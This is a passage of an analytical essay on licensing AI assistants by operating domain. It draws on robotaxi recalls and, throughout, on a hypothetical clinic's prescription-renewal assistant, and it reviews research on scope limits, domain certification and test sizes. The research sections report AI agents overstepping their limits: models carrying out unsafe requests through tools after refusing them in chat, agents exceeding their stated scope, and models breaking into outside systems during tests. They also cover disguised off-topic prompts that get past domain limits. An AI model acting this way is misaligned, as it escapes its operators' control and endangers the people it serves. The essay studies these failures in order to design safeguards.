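Freeway roadworks led to a stronger response. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo decided on a recall in June 2026 after several cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November the California DMV barred the company's cars from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV acted because three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was controlling traffic. Within days, Waymo filed two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles,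 according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The freeway ban shows an advantage of licensing by domain. The DMV could withdraw permission for freeways, where the cars were failing, without ending a city-street service that has a good safety record. With a single general licence, it would have had to choose between stopping the whole service and tolerating the hazard.

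ISO's checklist includes temporary structures, so roadworks in general were foreseeable. But defining an operating domain by a map and a few weather limits does not identify every event that might occur within it. A regulator could require separate tests for the rare events it can foresee, such as encounters with school buses, floods, and police officers directing traffic. For events it cannot foresee, it needs a quick way to hear from schools, police and fire departments, and the power to narrow the permit when they report a problem.

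### When the fallback causes harm

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The company later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that replies were slow, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

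Waiting for advice is a reasonable fallback for one car, but if hundreds of cars do it at the same moment, they can jam a city whose emergency services are already busy. The same problem would arise if 1,000 clinics all sent their requests to clinicians on one morning. A regulator should therefore test the fallback for a whole fleet at once, including the staff who are supposed to answer.

A stopped car can cause harm without hitting anyone. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in March 2026, and such delays rarely appear in federal crash reports. California's new rules partly fill this gap by requiring companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised.

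The worst known failure of a fallback involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is often right after a collision, but here it probably made her injuries worse.

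Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It cited the risk to the public and said that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its cars. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended before the car began to pull over. Cruise disputed this. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

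California's current rules make misrepresenting safety information a ground for immediate suspension, even if nobody has been hurt. This seems right, because a regulator learns about most failures from the company. If the regulator can't trust the company's reports, it can't know whether the cars are staying in their operating domain or whether that domain is safe.

Companies write their own descriptions of crashes, and these can mislead even when they are honest. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way from the company's description. Of 512 reports that named a police agency in a structured field, the model classified 240 as not serious enough to report to police, and in 237 of those the written description never mentioned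 the police. A permit should therefore require fixed data fields and sensor recordings as well as a written account.

### Why driving suits this approach

A robotaxi's only task is to drive people from one place to another. A passenger can choose the destination but can't use the car for a different task, whereas the clinic's patients can type anything they like.

Many of the conditions that matter in driving are easy to observe. A clock, a map and a rain gauge can show whether a car is inside its domain, even if the driving software is faulty. The failures above came from school bus signals, deep water, closed lanes and police officers, and none involved a car that had left its mapped area. A car can recognise such conditions only by interpreting the scene, much as it does when it drives. Many of the clinic's hardest cases present the same difficulty. To notice that a patient's fainting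 takes her request outside the licensed domain, the assistant needs the same understanding that it needs to handle the request well.

Finally, people can count crashes. A collision leaves damage, the car's sensors record it, and the other driver usually complains. Police and insurance records provide a human baseline, though researchers may have to spend months making them comparable with data from automated cars. By contrast, an AI assistant's wrong prescription renewal may have no visible effect for weeks, and if the patient then goes into hospital, her doctors may never connect this with the assistant's error. Few clinics could say how often their own staff make the same mistake, so a regulator might have to measure that before deciding how good the assistant needs to be.

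## Setting and enforcing a domain for general-purpose models

In 2023 Khlaaf proposed that anyone who wants to use a general-purpose model should first define an operational design domain (ODD) for it, as engineers do for driverless cars. An ODD narrows the range of uses, which is otherwise too wide to assess, so an assessor can ask what might go wrong in a specific use, such as renewing certain prescriptions for a defined group of patients.

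Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator has a standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle that might travel by land, sea or air. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and assessors don't have to evaluate it for every conceivable task first.

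The comparison works better for assessing risk than for enforcing limits. An airliner's design prevents it from operating as a submarine. The clinic may decide that its model should only renew prescriptions, but the model can still write sonnets and suggest diagnoses, so something other than its design has to keep it within its domain.

Khlaaf's taxonomy for describing a domain has five categories. The application is a field such as health, law or finance. Users and agents include patients, people whose data the system holds, and staff meant to supervise it. The vector is the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as the training data, the model or the interface. The last two categories are protected characteristics, such as age, race, disability and language, and assets, such as data, money and equipment.

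An assessor chooses the application, goes through the other categories and records the hazards that arise when they combine. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data underrepresents some groups. At the clinic, an assessor might find that the assistant misreads symptoms when patients write in a second language.

This is a good way to find hazards, but Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate their likelihood. The taxonomy also has no category for what the system may do or how much it may do without a person involved.

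### The Agent Reliability Profile

Both are central to a scheme for banks proposed in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026). Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Under the scheme, a bank would describe each AI agent by its autonomy, its ODD, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The bank would then claim that the agent works reliably within those limits, and testers could try to disprove this.

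An Agent Reliability Profile covers one deployment, including the model version, tools and permissions, and states the conditions under which people can rely on that deployment. Despite its name, it is not a competence profile. The draft defines five tiers of autonomy, and the examples in the last column apply them to the clinic.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue | At the clinic |
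|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | A person is already doing the task | Summarises a patient's record |
| T1 | Takes single actions, each at a person's request | That person | Fills in one renewal form when a clinician asks |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves every important action | That person | Prepares a renewal and waits for approval |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set warning signs | A person, after a handoff | Issues routine renewals and refers doubtful ones |
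| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by entering a tested safe state | Issues renewals overnight with nobody on duty |

An agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets a U, for "unprofiled".

The clinic's assistant fits T3 rather than T4, because conventional software cannot tell that a patient's fainting puts her renewal outside the domain. Hsu and colleagues say the main risk of T3 is the handoff, since people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and inattentive. They suggest measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge an alert and to take control. A well-built T4 system could be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human backup.

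The tier also depends on what people do in practice. If clinicians have to approve every renewal but the log shows that they accept everything within seconds, the draft would class the assistant as T3, whatever its settings. Evidence for T2 includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong proposals planted by testers. This evidence separates careful review from batch approval, a distinction the medical-software grid doesn't make.

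The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, roughly in order of how hard they are to undo and how much harm they can do, and records the sensitivity of the data separately. The classes are reading (A1), analysing (A2), drafting for a person (A3), recommending (A4), writing internal notes (A5), committing internal changes (A6), contacting outsiders (A7), making limited transactions (A8), moving money (A9), filing with regulators (A10), changing permissions or infrastructure (A11), and creating or empowering other agents (A12). Judged by its actions alone, an agent that only reads is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, even if the reading agent works unsupervised.

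A claim for the clinic's assistant might look like this.

| Part of the claim | Terms |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | T3 |
| ODD | Renewals at an unchanged dose, for adult patients of one clinic who are not pregnant, from a list of 40 drugs, during opening hours |
| Permitted actions | Read the patient's own record; message the patient; create a renewal that a clinician can cancel for two hours; refer a request |
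| Prohibited actions | Change a dose; start a new drug; open another patient's record; alter its own permissions; pass the task to another agent |
| Controls | Software that blocks unlisted drugs and doses; access to one patient's record at a time; a log of every action; a pharmacist's weekly sample |
| Minimum conditions | No attempt at a prohibited action during testing; referral of at least 99% of planted warning signs |

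The minimum conditions are pass-or-fail, so a good average cannot make up for failing one. The first condition counts attempts as well as successes. If the assistant tries to double a dose and the software stops it, no patient is harmed, but the attempt still gives the testers evidence about the assistant's disposition.

Prescription renewals don't fit neatly into any one of the twelve classes. A renewal that a clinician can cancel resembles A8, whose examples include a trade with a cancellation window. A renewal that goes straight to the pharmacy is closer to A9. Hsu and colleagues say that experts in other fields would have to work out their own details, especially for the ODD.

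The evidence for a claim can reach three levels. At Level 1, the clinic compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the assistant. This can still uncover problems, such as a policy that promises read-only access when the assistant's login allows changes. At Level 2, the clinic tests the assistant in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The four parts of the claim can be at different levels, and the claim's overall level is the lowest of them. If a clinic's software controls were independently tested but it had only a written assurance about its human reviewers, its claim would be at Level 1.

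Assessors can also test an agent on hidden scenarios in a shared environment, which makes results comparable between institutions. Hsu and colleagues report these results separately because the shared environment may differ from the real one.

A licensing authority would probably want Level 3 for unreviewed renewals, and small clinics might struggle to pay for it. The draft offers a partial solution for agents built on a common platform. An assessor could verify the platform's controls once, for example by trying to make any agent on it open the wrong record, and each clinic could then cite the result. This would cover only containment, so each clinic would still need evidence that its assistant makes good decisions.

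The draft contains worked examples but no results from real deployments. The first step in its plan is to check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. This is sensible because two graders can easily disagree about the clinic's risk category.

### Drawing a boundary in words

The ODD is probably the hardest part of the claim to enforce. A driving ODD can set a measurable limit, such as 45 mph, but the clinic's ODD is "renewal of an existing prescription", and a patient's message may be only partly about that. For example, a patient might ask for more lisinopril and whether she can take ibuprofen with it. The ibuprofen question is not a renewal request, but it bears on the renewal because the combination can damage the kidneys. Other patients might ask for a husband's tablets along with their own, or whether they still need the drug at all.

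The clinic would do better to list what the assistant may handle and send everything else to a clinician. Writing a rule for each of these requests wouldn't be enough, because patients would keep thinking of others. Even with a list, the assistant has to detect when a message contains something that isn't on it.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well models stay within a domain set by their instructions. They wrote instructions for 21 agents with narrow jobs, stating what each should answer and what it should refuse. Each agent then received valid requests, plainly off-topic exam questions, and the same exam questions disguised as valid requests. Qwen-3 235B, a large open model, accepted 99% of the valid requests and refused 99% of the plain off-topic questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. Llama-3.3 70B refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the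 disguised ones. Mistral 24B refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also 27% of the valid requests.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test was also easier than the clinic's task, because the off-topic questions came from general-knowledge exams and the team kept a valid request only if all three annotators agreed that it was valid. The test therefore leaves out questions on which sensible people might disagree, like the one about ibuprofen.

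Lei and colleagues treat any off-topic answer as a sign that the operator has lost control of the agent. A licensing authority should care more about the consequences of the answer. If a patient tricks a clinic's assistant into doing algebra, the clinic loses a little money, but if the assistant answers a sincere question about ibuprofen, the patient could end up in hospital.

A conversation can also leave the domain gradually, with no single message that marks the exit. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested three models in long dialogues with simulated psychiatric patients, and all three eventually crossed the boundaries set for them. They did so sooner when the simulated patient adapted its questions to their answers. The models told patients with unwarranted certainty that all would be well, took on the role of a professional, or encouraged patients to depend on them. They seldom gave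 explicit treatment advice.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about therapy and philosophy consistently moved the models away from their usual role as an assistant, even though nobody was trying to cause this.

At the clinic, a patient might ask for a renewal, add that the tablets make her tired, then say that she has felt low for weeks and ask whether that is normal. The system might reply, "That's common and should pass." This may be wrong, but a filter for treatment advice would miss it because it isn't treatment advice. The licence could require a clinician to take over after a set number of messages, perhaps six. Testers should also use whole conversations, since single questions would not reveal this kind of failure.

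### Boundaries on topic, action and data

A topic boundary limits what a conversation is about, an action boundary limits what the agent does, and a data boundary limits what it reads or passes on. An agent can break any one of these while respecting the others. If the assistant doubles a patient's dose, it breaks an action boundary, though it has stayed on the topic of her prescription and used only her record. If it looks in her husband's record to answer her question, it breaks a data boundary and his confidentiality, even if it changes nothing.

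*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) counts departures from the permitted scope separately from departures from the permitted use of data. In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to set up a poll for scheduling a planning meeting. An agent that also sends out calendar invitations for a particular time has exceeded the permitted scope. A topic boundary would not catch this, because the agent is still organising the same meeting.

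A refusal in words also doesn't guarantee that the agent will not act. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, some in ordinary chat and some with tools available. Models that refused an unsafe request in chat often carried it out when they had a tool for it. In the worst cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused. A regulator who tested the clinic's assistant only by asking it questions would overestimate its safety.

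More capable models do not reliably stay within their scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models tasks with a scope stated in words, and they stayed within it in 34% to 87% of runs. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the automated judge flagged some harmless runs as violations. Results varied widely among the most capable models, so a regulator could not have used a competence profile to predict which ones would keep to their scope.

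*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information arrives at different stages. The patient's message shows whether she wants a different dose, but only her record shows whether her last kidney test is recent enough, and only the pharmacy system's response shows whether the order has gone through twice.

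They also extend the driving ODD to cover who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. Their architecture, which they sketch but do not test, reduces an agent's autonomy when conditions worsen. If the clinic's connection to the laboratory failed, the assistant could switch from issuing renewals to recommending them. This is less drastic than shutting down, and software can easily detect a lost connection.

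### Domain certification

Testing a sample of prompts can show that a model usually stays on topic, but it cannot rule out an off-topic response to a prompt that nobody has tried. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt.

They begin with a single forbidden response, *y*. A model has an "atomic certificate" for *y* if its probability of producing exactly that response never exceeds a stated limit, whatever the prompt *x*:

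L(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε_y for every *x*

A "domain certificate" applies one limit, ε, to every response in a set of forbidden responses.

Their algorithm, VALID, achieves this with two models. L is a capable general-purpose model. G, the "guide", is a much smaller model that learns only from text within the domain. The operator chooses a threshold *k* and a maximum number of attempts *T*. VALID then works as follows:

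1. L reads the prompt and writes a response of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. The system calculates the probability that L would write this response to this prompt, and the probability that G would write it without seeing any prompt.
3. It accepts the response if log₂[L(*y* | *x*) / G(*y*)] ≤ *kN*.
4. If it rejects the response, L tries again. After *T* rejections, the system declines to answer.

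The test in step 3 accepts a response only if L(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × G(*y*). A single attempt therefore cannot produce and accept *y* with a higher probability than that, and *T* attempts can raise the probability at most *T* times. If M is the combined system, then

M(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × G(*y*)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker might find a prompt that makes L almost certain to write advice on tax fraud, but the prompt does not affect G's probability for that advice.

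For a forbidden response of 20 tokens, with *k* = 3 and *T* = 1, the first factor is 2^60, or about 10^18. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, then G(*y*) is 10^−40 and the bound is about 10^−22, so the response will practically never appear. If the guide gives each token 0.1, then G(*y*) is 10^−20 and the bound is about 1%. At 0.125 per token, the bound reaches 100% and so provides no guarantee.

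So the guarantee depends heavily on how low a probability the guide assigns to the forbidden text. It is especially weak for short responses. At 0.1 per token, the bound for a four-token response is 41%, and a dangerous answer at the clinic could be as short as "Yes, that's fine."

The team tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer-science news and medical questions. With the threshold set to wrongly reject 10% of on-topic responses, 95% of the off-topic responses in each experiment had a bound below 10^−10. In the medical experiment, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide was about one-fortieth of its size. Getting a domain certificate of 10^−5 for the off-topic test set required wrongly rejecting 15% of on-topic responses.

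The team also measured how much certification reduced useful answers on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. A question counted toward the score only if L answered it correctly and the system accepted a correct written response. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with one at 10^−5 and 47.7% at 10^−10.

Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests a second would need a certificate of about 10^−9 if its operator could tolerate one off-topic response a year. That calculation works only for one particular forbidden response, because the certificate limits the probability of each response separately. If there were a million forbidden responses, each with a limit of 10^−5, the limits would add up to 10. A probability can't exceed 1, so that total wouldn't restrict the chance of getting any one of them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can calculate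 the sum over all forbidden responses, and they base their domain certificate on a finite test set.

The certificate also doesn't cover whether an answer is correct. The researchers point out that because the guide doesn't use the prompt, a tax adviser's "Once a year" could pass as an answer to "How often should I shower?" At the clinic, "Take one tablet twice a day" could be right for one drug and an overdose of another. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite.

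The medical experiment used off-topic material from fields such as geography. The most dangerous responses that the clinic forbids, such as a changed dose or a mistaken diagnosis, look much more like the permitted ones. VALID could make a prescription assistant extremely unlikely to write a given page of tax advice, but it would do little to stop it from making a bad renewal.

### Limits in software and limits in words

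For actions, the clinic can get a stronger guarantee with less effort by not giving the assistant the ability to take them. If the assistant's login to the prescribing system does not allow dose changes, no prompt can make the assistant change a dose.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call limits of this kind symbolic guardrails, meaning ordinary program code that checks an action before it happens. The alternatives are to state the rule in the model's instructions or to have a second model judge the action, but neither can guarantee compliance. In one widely used test, an airline's AI agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it appeared only in the instructions. A simple check of the flight's status would have prevented this.

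The researchers reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% did not state requirements precisely enough to verify. They then examined the requirements for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and simple checks were enough for 95% of those. For the medical assistant, the share was 60%. AI models wrote the medical requirements, so a real hospital's might differ.

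Finally, the team ran the agents with the rules only in words and again with software enforcement.

| Test | Tasks with a violation, words only | Tasks completed, words only | Tasks completed, with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, hostile users | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

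Software enforcement guaranteed that there were no violations, because the code that detected them in the first run blocked them in the second. The agents also completed more tasks with enforcement in every comparison, although the airline gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can use the error message to see what it did wrong and try a permitted action instead.

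Narrow tools reduced rule-breaking even without the checks. The agent broke a rule in 39% of ordinary tasks when it had general-purpose tools for reading and changing medical records, and in 23% when it had eight specific tools instead. It also completed slightly fewer tasks with the specific tools.

Software could not enforce some rules, which concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a procedure, and matters of common sense. The clinic's most important rule, to refer any patient who mentions a worrying new symptom, is one of these common-sense rules. The clinic could add a cruder rule that software can enforce, such as blocking a renewal if the message contains "faint", "dizzy" or "chest pain". This would catch the patient who fainted twice, but it would miss "I keep blacking out" and needlessly block "I nearly fainted when I saw the price". As an extra layer, it is still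 probably worth a few needless referrals.

Writing software limits also takes expertise. The researchers left ten of the enforceable medical requirements out of their experiment because they lacked the medical knowledge to specify them, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The clinic's pharmacist would have to supply such details and keep them up to date.

Safety engineers routinely surround an unreliable component with simpler, more reliable ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this for AI because testing alone cannot justify confidence in very low failure rates, and engineers do not understand the inner workings of AI models well enough to provide the remaining evidence. They accept that some guards will need AI themselves, since a self-driving car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, and a guard against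 missed symptoms at the clinic has to interpret what patients write. For those cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of different guards, with conventional software as the last layer wherever possible.

A limit can also be stated but not enforced. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The clinic's regulator should therefore have testers log in with the assistant's credentials and try to change a dose or open the wrong record.

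The licence should also specify how the clinic enforces each limit. Software can check the drug, the dose, the length of the renewal, the time of day and whose record the assistant opens. It cannot reliably check whether a symptom matters, whether a patient has become pregnant since her last visit, or whether the person typing is the patient. Once testers have confirmed that the software works, they can spend most of their effort on the limits that depend on the model's judgement.

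## How much testing a licence requires

Suppose the clinic's regulator will accept at most one dangerous renewal in 10,000. The testers must then decide how many renewals to check before they can say the assistant meets this limit.

### The rule of three

If the assistant's true rate of dangerous errors is *p*, it handles one renewal safely with probability 1 − *p*. It handles *n* in a row safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, as long as the renewals are independent of one another. The testers want a run so long that an assistant at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

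(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 renewals without a dangerous error.

Here, "95% confidence" means that an assistant at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. The chance that this particular assistant is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

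A test that permits one error has to be longer. An assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit must have only a 5% chance of making at most one error, which takes about 47,000 renewals. The testers should choose the length and the permitted number of errors in advance, because extending a test after a bad result gives a weak system extra chances to pass.

The test is also hard for good systems to pass. An assistant that makes one dangerous error in 20,000 renewals has half the error rate the licence allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 renewals without a dangerous error. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 285,000.

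All of this concerns the average over the clinic's requests, so an assistant could meet the limit and still be dangerous for one class of medicine. The table assumes that the clinic handles 1,000 renewals a month.

| What the testers want to show | Renewals to check | Time at one clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate below 1 in 10,000, no errors in the test | 30,000 | 2.5 years |
| The same, with one error in the test | 47,000 | 4 years |
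| Rate below 1 in 10,000 for each of 12 classes of medicine, no errors | 360,000 | 30 years |

The last row holds only if patients use all 12 classes equally. If only one renewal in 50 is for a blood thinner, the clinic would need 125 years to see 30,000 blood thinner renewals.

Medicines are only one way to divide the cases. Ten conditions, such as age, kidney function, language and number of other drugs, with three values each, make 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. A test of 30,000 renewals could include at most about half of them, and testing each combination separately against the limit would take nearly 1.8 billion renewals. Covering every pair of values is much easier because there are only 405 pairs, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as when an elderly patient with weak kidneys has just started taking ibuprofen.

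### Deaths on the road and failures in flight

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. It started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

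That is the most favourable case. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Testing for more common events takes far less driving: 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

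Using more cars would cover the miles faster. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, correctly calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company can put that many cars on the road only after someone has decided that they are safe enough. Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles without a human driver, after regulators let them onto public roads.

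Butler and Finelli had made a more general argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose flight software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this limit would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

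Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For six real programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have three teams write the software separately and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment they cite, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as checking the whole system would.

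A limit of 1 in 10,000 is far less extreme than this, and an exception that Butler and Finelli allow also helps the clinic. If a system receives inputs slowly in service but can process them fast, testers can get through them quickly. The assistant could work through years of old requests in a day, but checking its answers would take longer. At two minutes each, a pharmacist would need 1,000 hours to check 30,000 renewals. A company that supplies many clinics could afford that, but a single clinic probably couldn't.

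However, wide use may call for a stricter limit. If 1,000 clinics issue 12 million renewals a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1,200 dangerous renewals a year. Holding the total to about one would require a rate of 1 in 12 million and a test of 36 million renewals without an error.

### What the count assumes

Bloomfield and Rushby think a valid statistical test is hard to run even for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Testers must draw cases at random from real use, reproduce the real surroundings, and judge every result correctly. They must also assume that the future will resemble the past.

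The cases at the clinic might not be independent. Suppose 30,000 old renewals come from 3,000 patients, ten each. If the assistant misreads a patient's record, it may misread it all ten times. In the worst case, the test contains only 3,000 separate trials and supports a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The test cases might also differ from real use. The old requests are messages patients wrote to people, and patients may tell a machine more or less than they would tell a receptionist. Suppose 10% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the assistant makes a dangerous error on one in 500 of those. Those errors alone would cause two dangerous renewals in 10,000 requests, twice the limit, however long the test was.

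Finally, the pharmacist who checks the answers will miss some errors. If she catches 80% of the dangerous ones, the clean run has to be 37,500 renewals long instead of 30,000.

Doubts like these can make a long run of error-free tests count against a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which an assessor is initially 75% confident that some software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but isn't sure that the tests are independent. As error-free tests accumulate, the confidence the assessor can justify in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 rises and then falls. A long run without errors may mean that the cases are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. A regulator who sees 300,000 renewals without an error should therefore examine the test, perhaps by planting mistakes to see whether the pharmacist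 finds them.

### Ways to manage with fewer trials

Narrowing the domain reduces the number of separate claims to test and may justify a higher limit on the error rate, though the 3/*p* rule still applies. Dropping nine of the 12 classes of medicine cuts the number of test renewals from 360,000 to 90,000. If wrong renewals in the remaining three rarely do lasting harm, the regulator might accept an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, and 9,000 renewals would be enough. This works only if the assistant stays within those three classes, which conventional software can enforce.

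Testers can also take account of what they knew before the test. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can really justify. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a conservative version that asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every set of prior beliefs that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

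θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question, with a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. For the clinic, with a goal of one dangerous error in a million, the same formula gives about 7,500 renewals at 90% and 52,000 at 10%. The method reduces the testing needed only if the assessor's prior confidence is above about 50%.

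A single dangerous error during testing can cancel this reduction in the testing required. Suppose the assessor also believes that no such assistant could do better than one dangerous error in a billion renewals. One error would then raise the requirement from 7,500 renewals to about 120,000, because an assistant with that error rate would almost never fail so early.

So the method depends on what justifies the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The clinic has one, the software that blocks unlisted drugs and doses, but it gives no grounds for confidence that the assistant will notice a worrying symptom. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in an error rate of one in a million for a language model, and competence profiles are certainly not accurate enough at present to do so.

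Another approach is to count a more common event instead of the rare harm. If one wrong renewal in 50 is dangerous, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for dangerous errors corresponds to 1 in 200 for all errors, and 600 renewals without an error would be enough. This works only if the share of errors that are dangerous stays the same, which it may not. In the colonoscopy study, o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4.1 but about as many harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues warn against judging driverless cars by how often a safety driver takes over, since companies could improve that number without making the cars safer.

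Poor records make this worse. A log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions but not whether they were false alarms or missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The clinic should at least record needless referrals and dangerous renewals separately.

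Simulation lets testers concentrate on the dangerous cases. If one request in 500 mentions fainting, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 60 that do. Testers could write 60 such messages in an afternoon. If the assistant handles them all correctly, its error rate on such requests is probably below 1 in 20, so fainting contributes less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall error rate. This works only if the testers think of fainting, know how common it is, and write messages that resemble real ones. Even foreseeable hazards can cause failures, as when Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses.

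Staged release gathers the remaining evidence in real use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only deployment can resolve the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby think that a developer can solve this by starting with a small deployment. Without other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* failure-free hours, but with strong prior assurance they can support a prediction of about 10*n*. A developer might then run a few systems for a year based on a modest test, and use the evidence from that year to support a larger release.

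The first users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby find this acceptable because the estimated risk has to be tolerable at every stage. Their reasoning, like the conservative Bayesian method, requires strong assurance at the start. It also requires someone to notice the failures, and wrong renewals are harder to notice than crashes.

Safeguards reduce what the model has to achieve. If a second check catches 90% of dangerous renewals before they take effect, the assistant's own rate of dangerous renewals can be as high as 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 clean renewals to show. The 90% figure would be supported if the check caught all of another 30 planted mistakes. Together, these tests are about a tenth the size of the original. (Each claim has its own 5% risk of being wrong, so a careful regulator would ask for somewhat more.) But the planted mistakes have to resemble the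 ones the assistant really makes, and those are so rare that nobody has a collection to copy. If the second check is another language model, it may well overlook the same symptoms as the assistant, much as Butler and Finelli's voting programs could fail together.

### Safety cases

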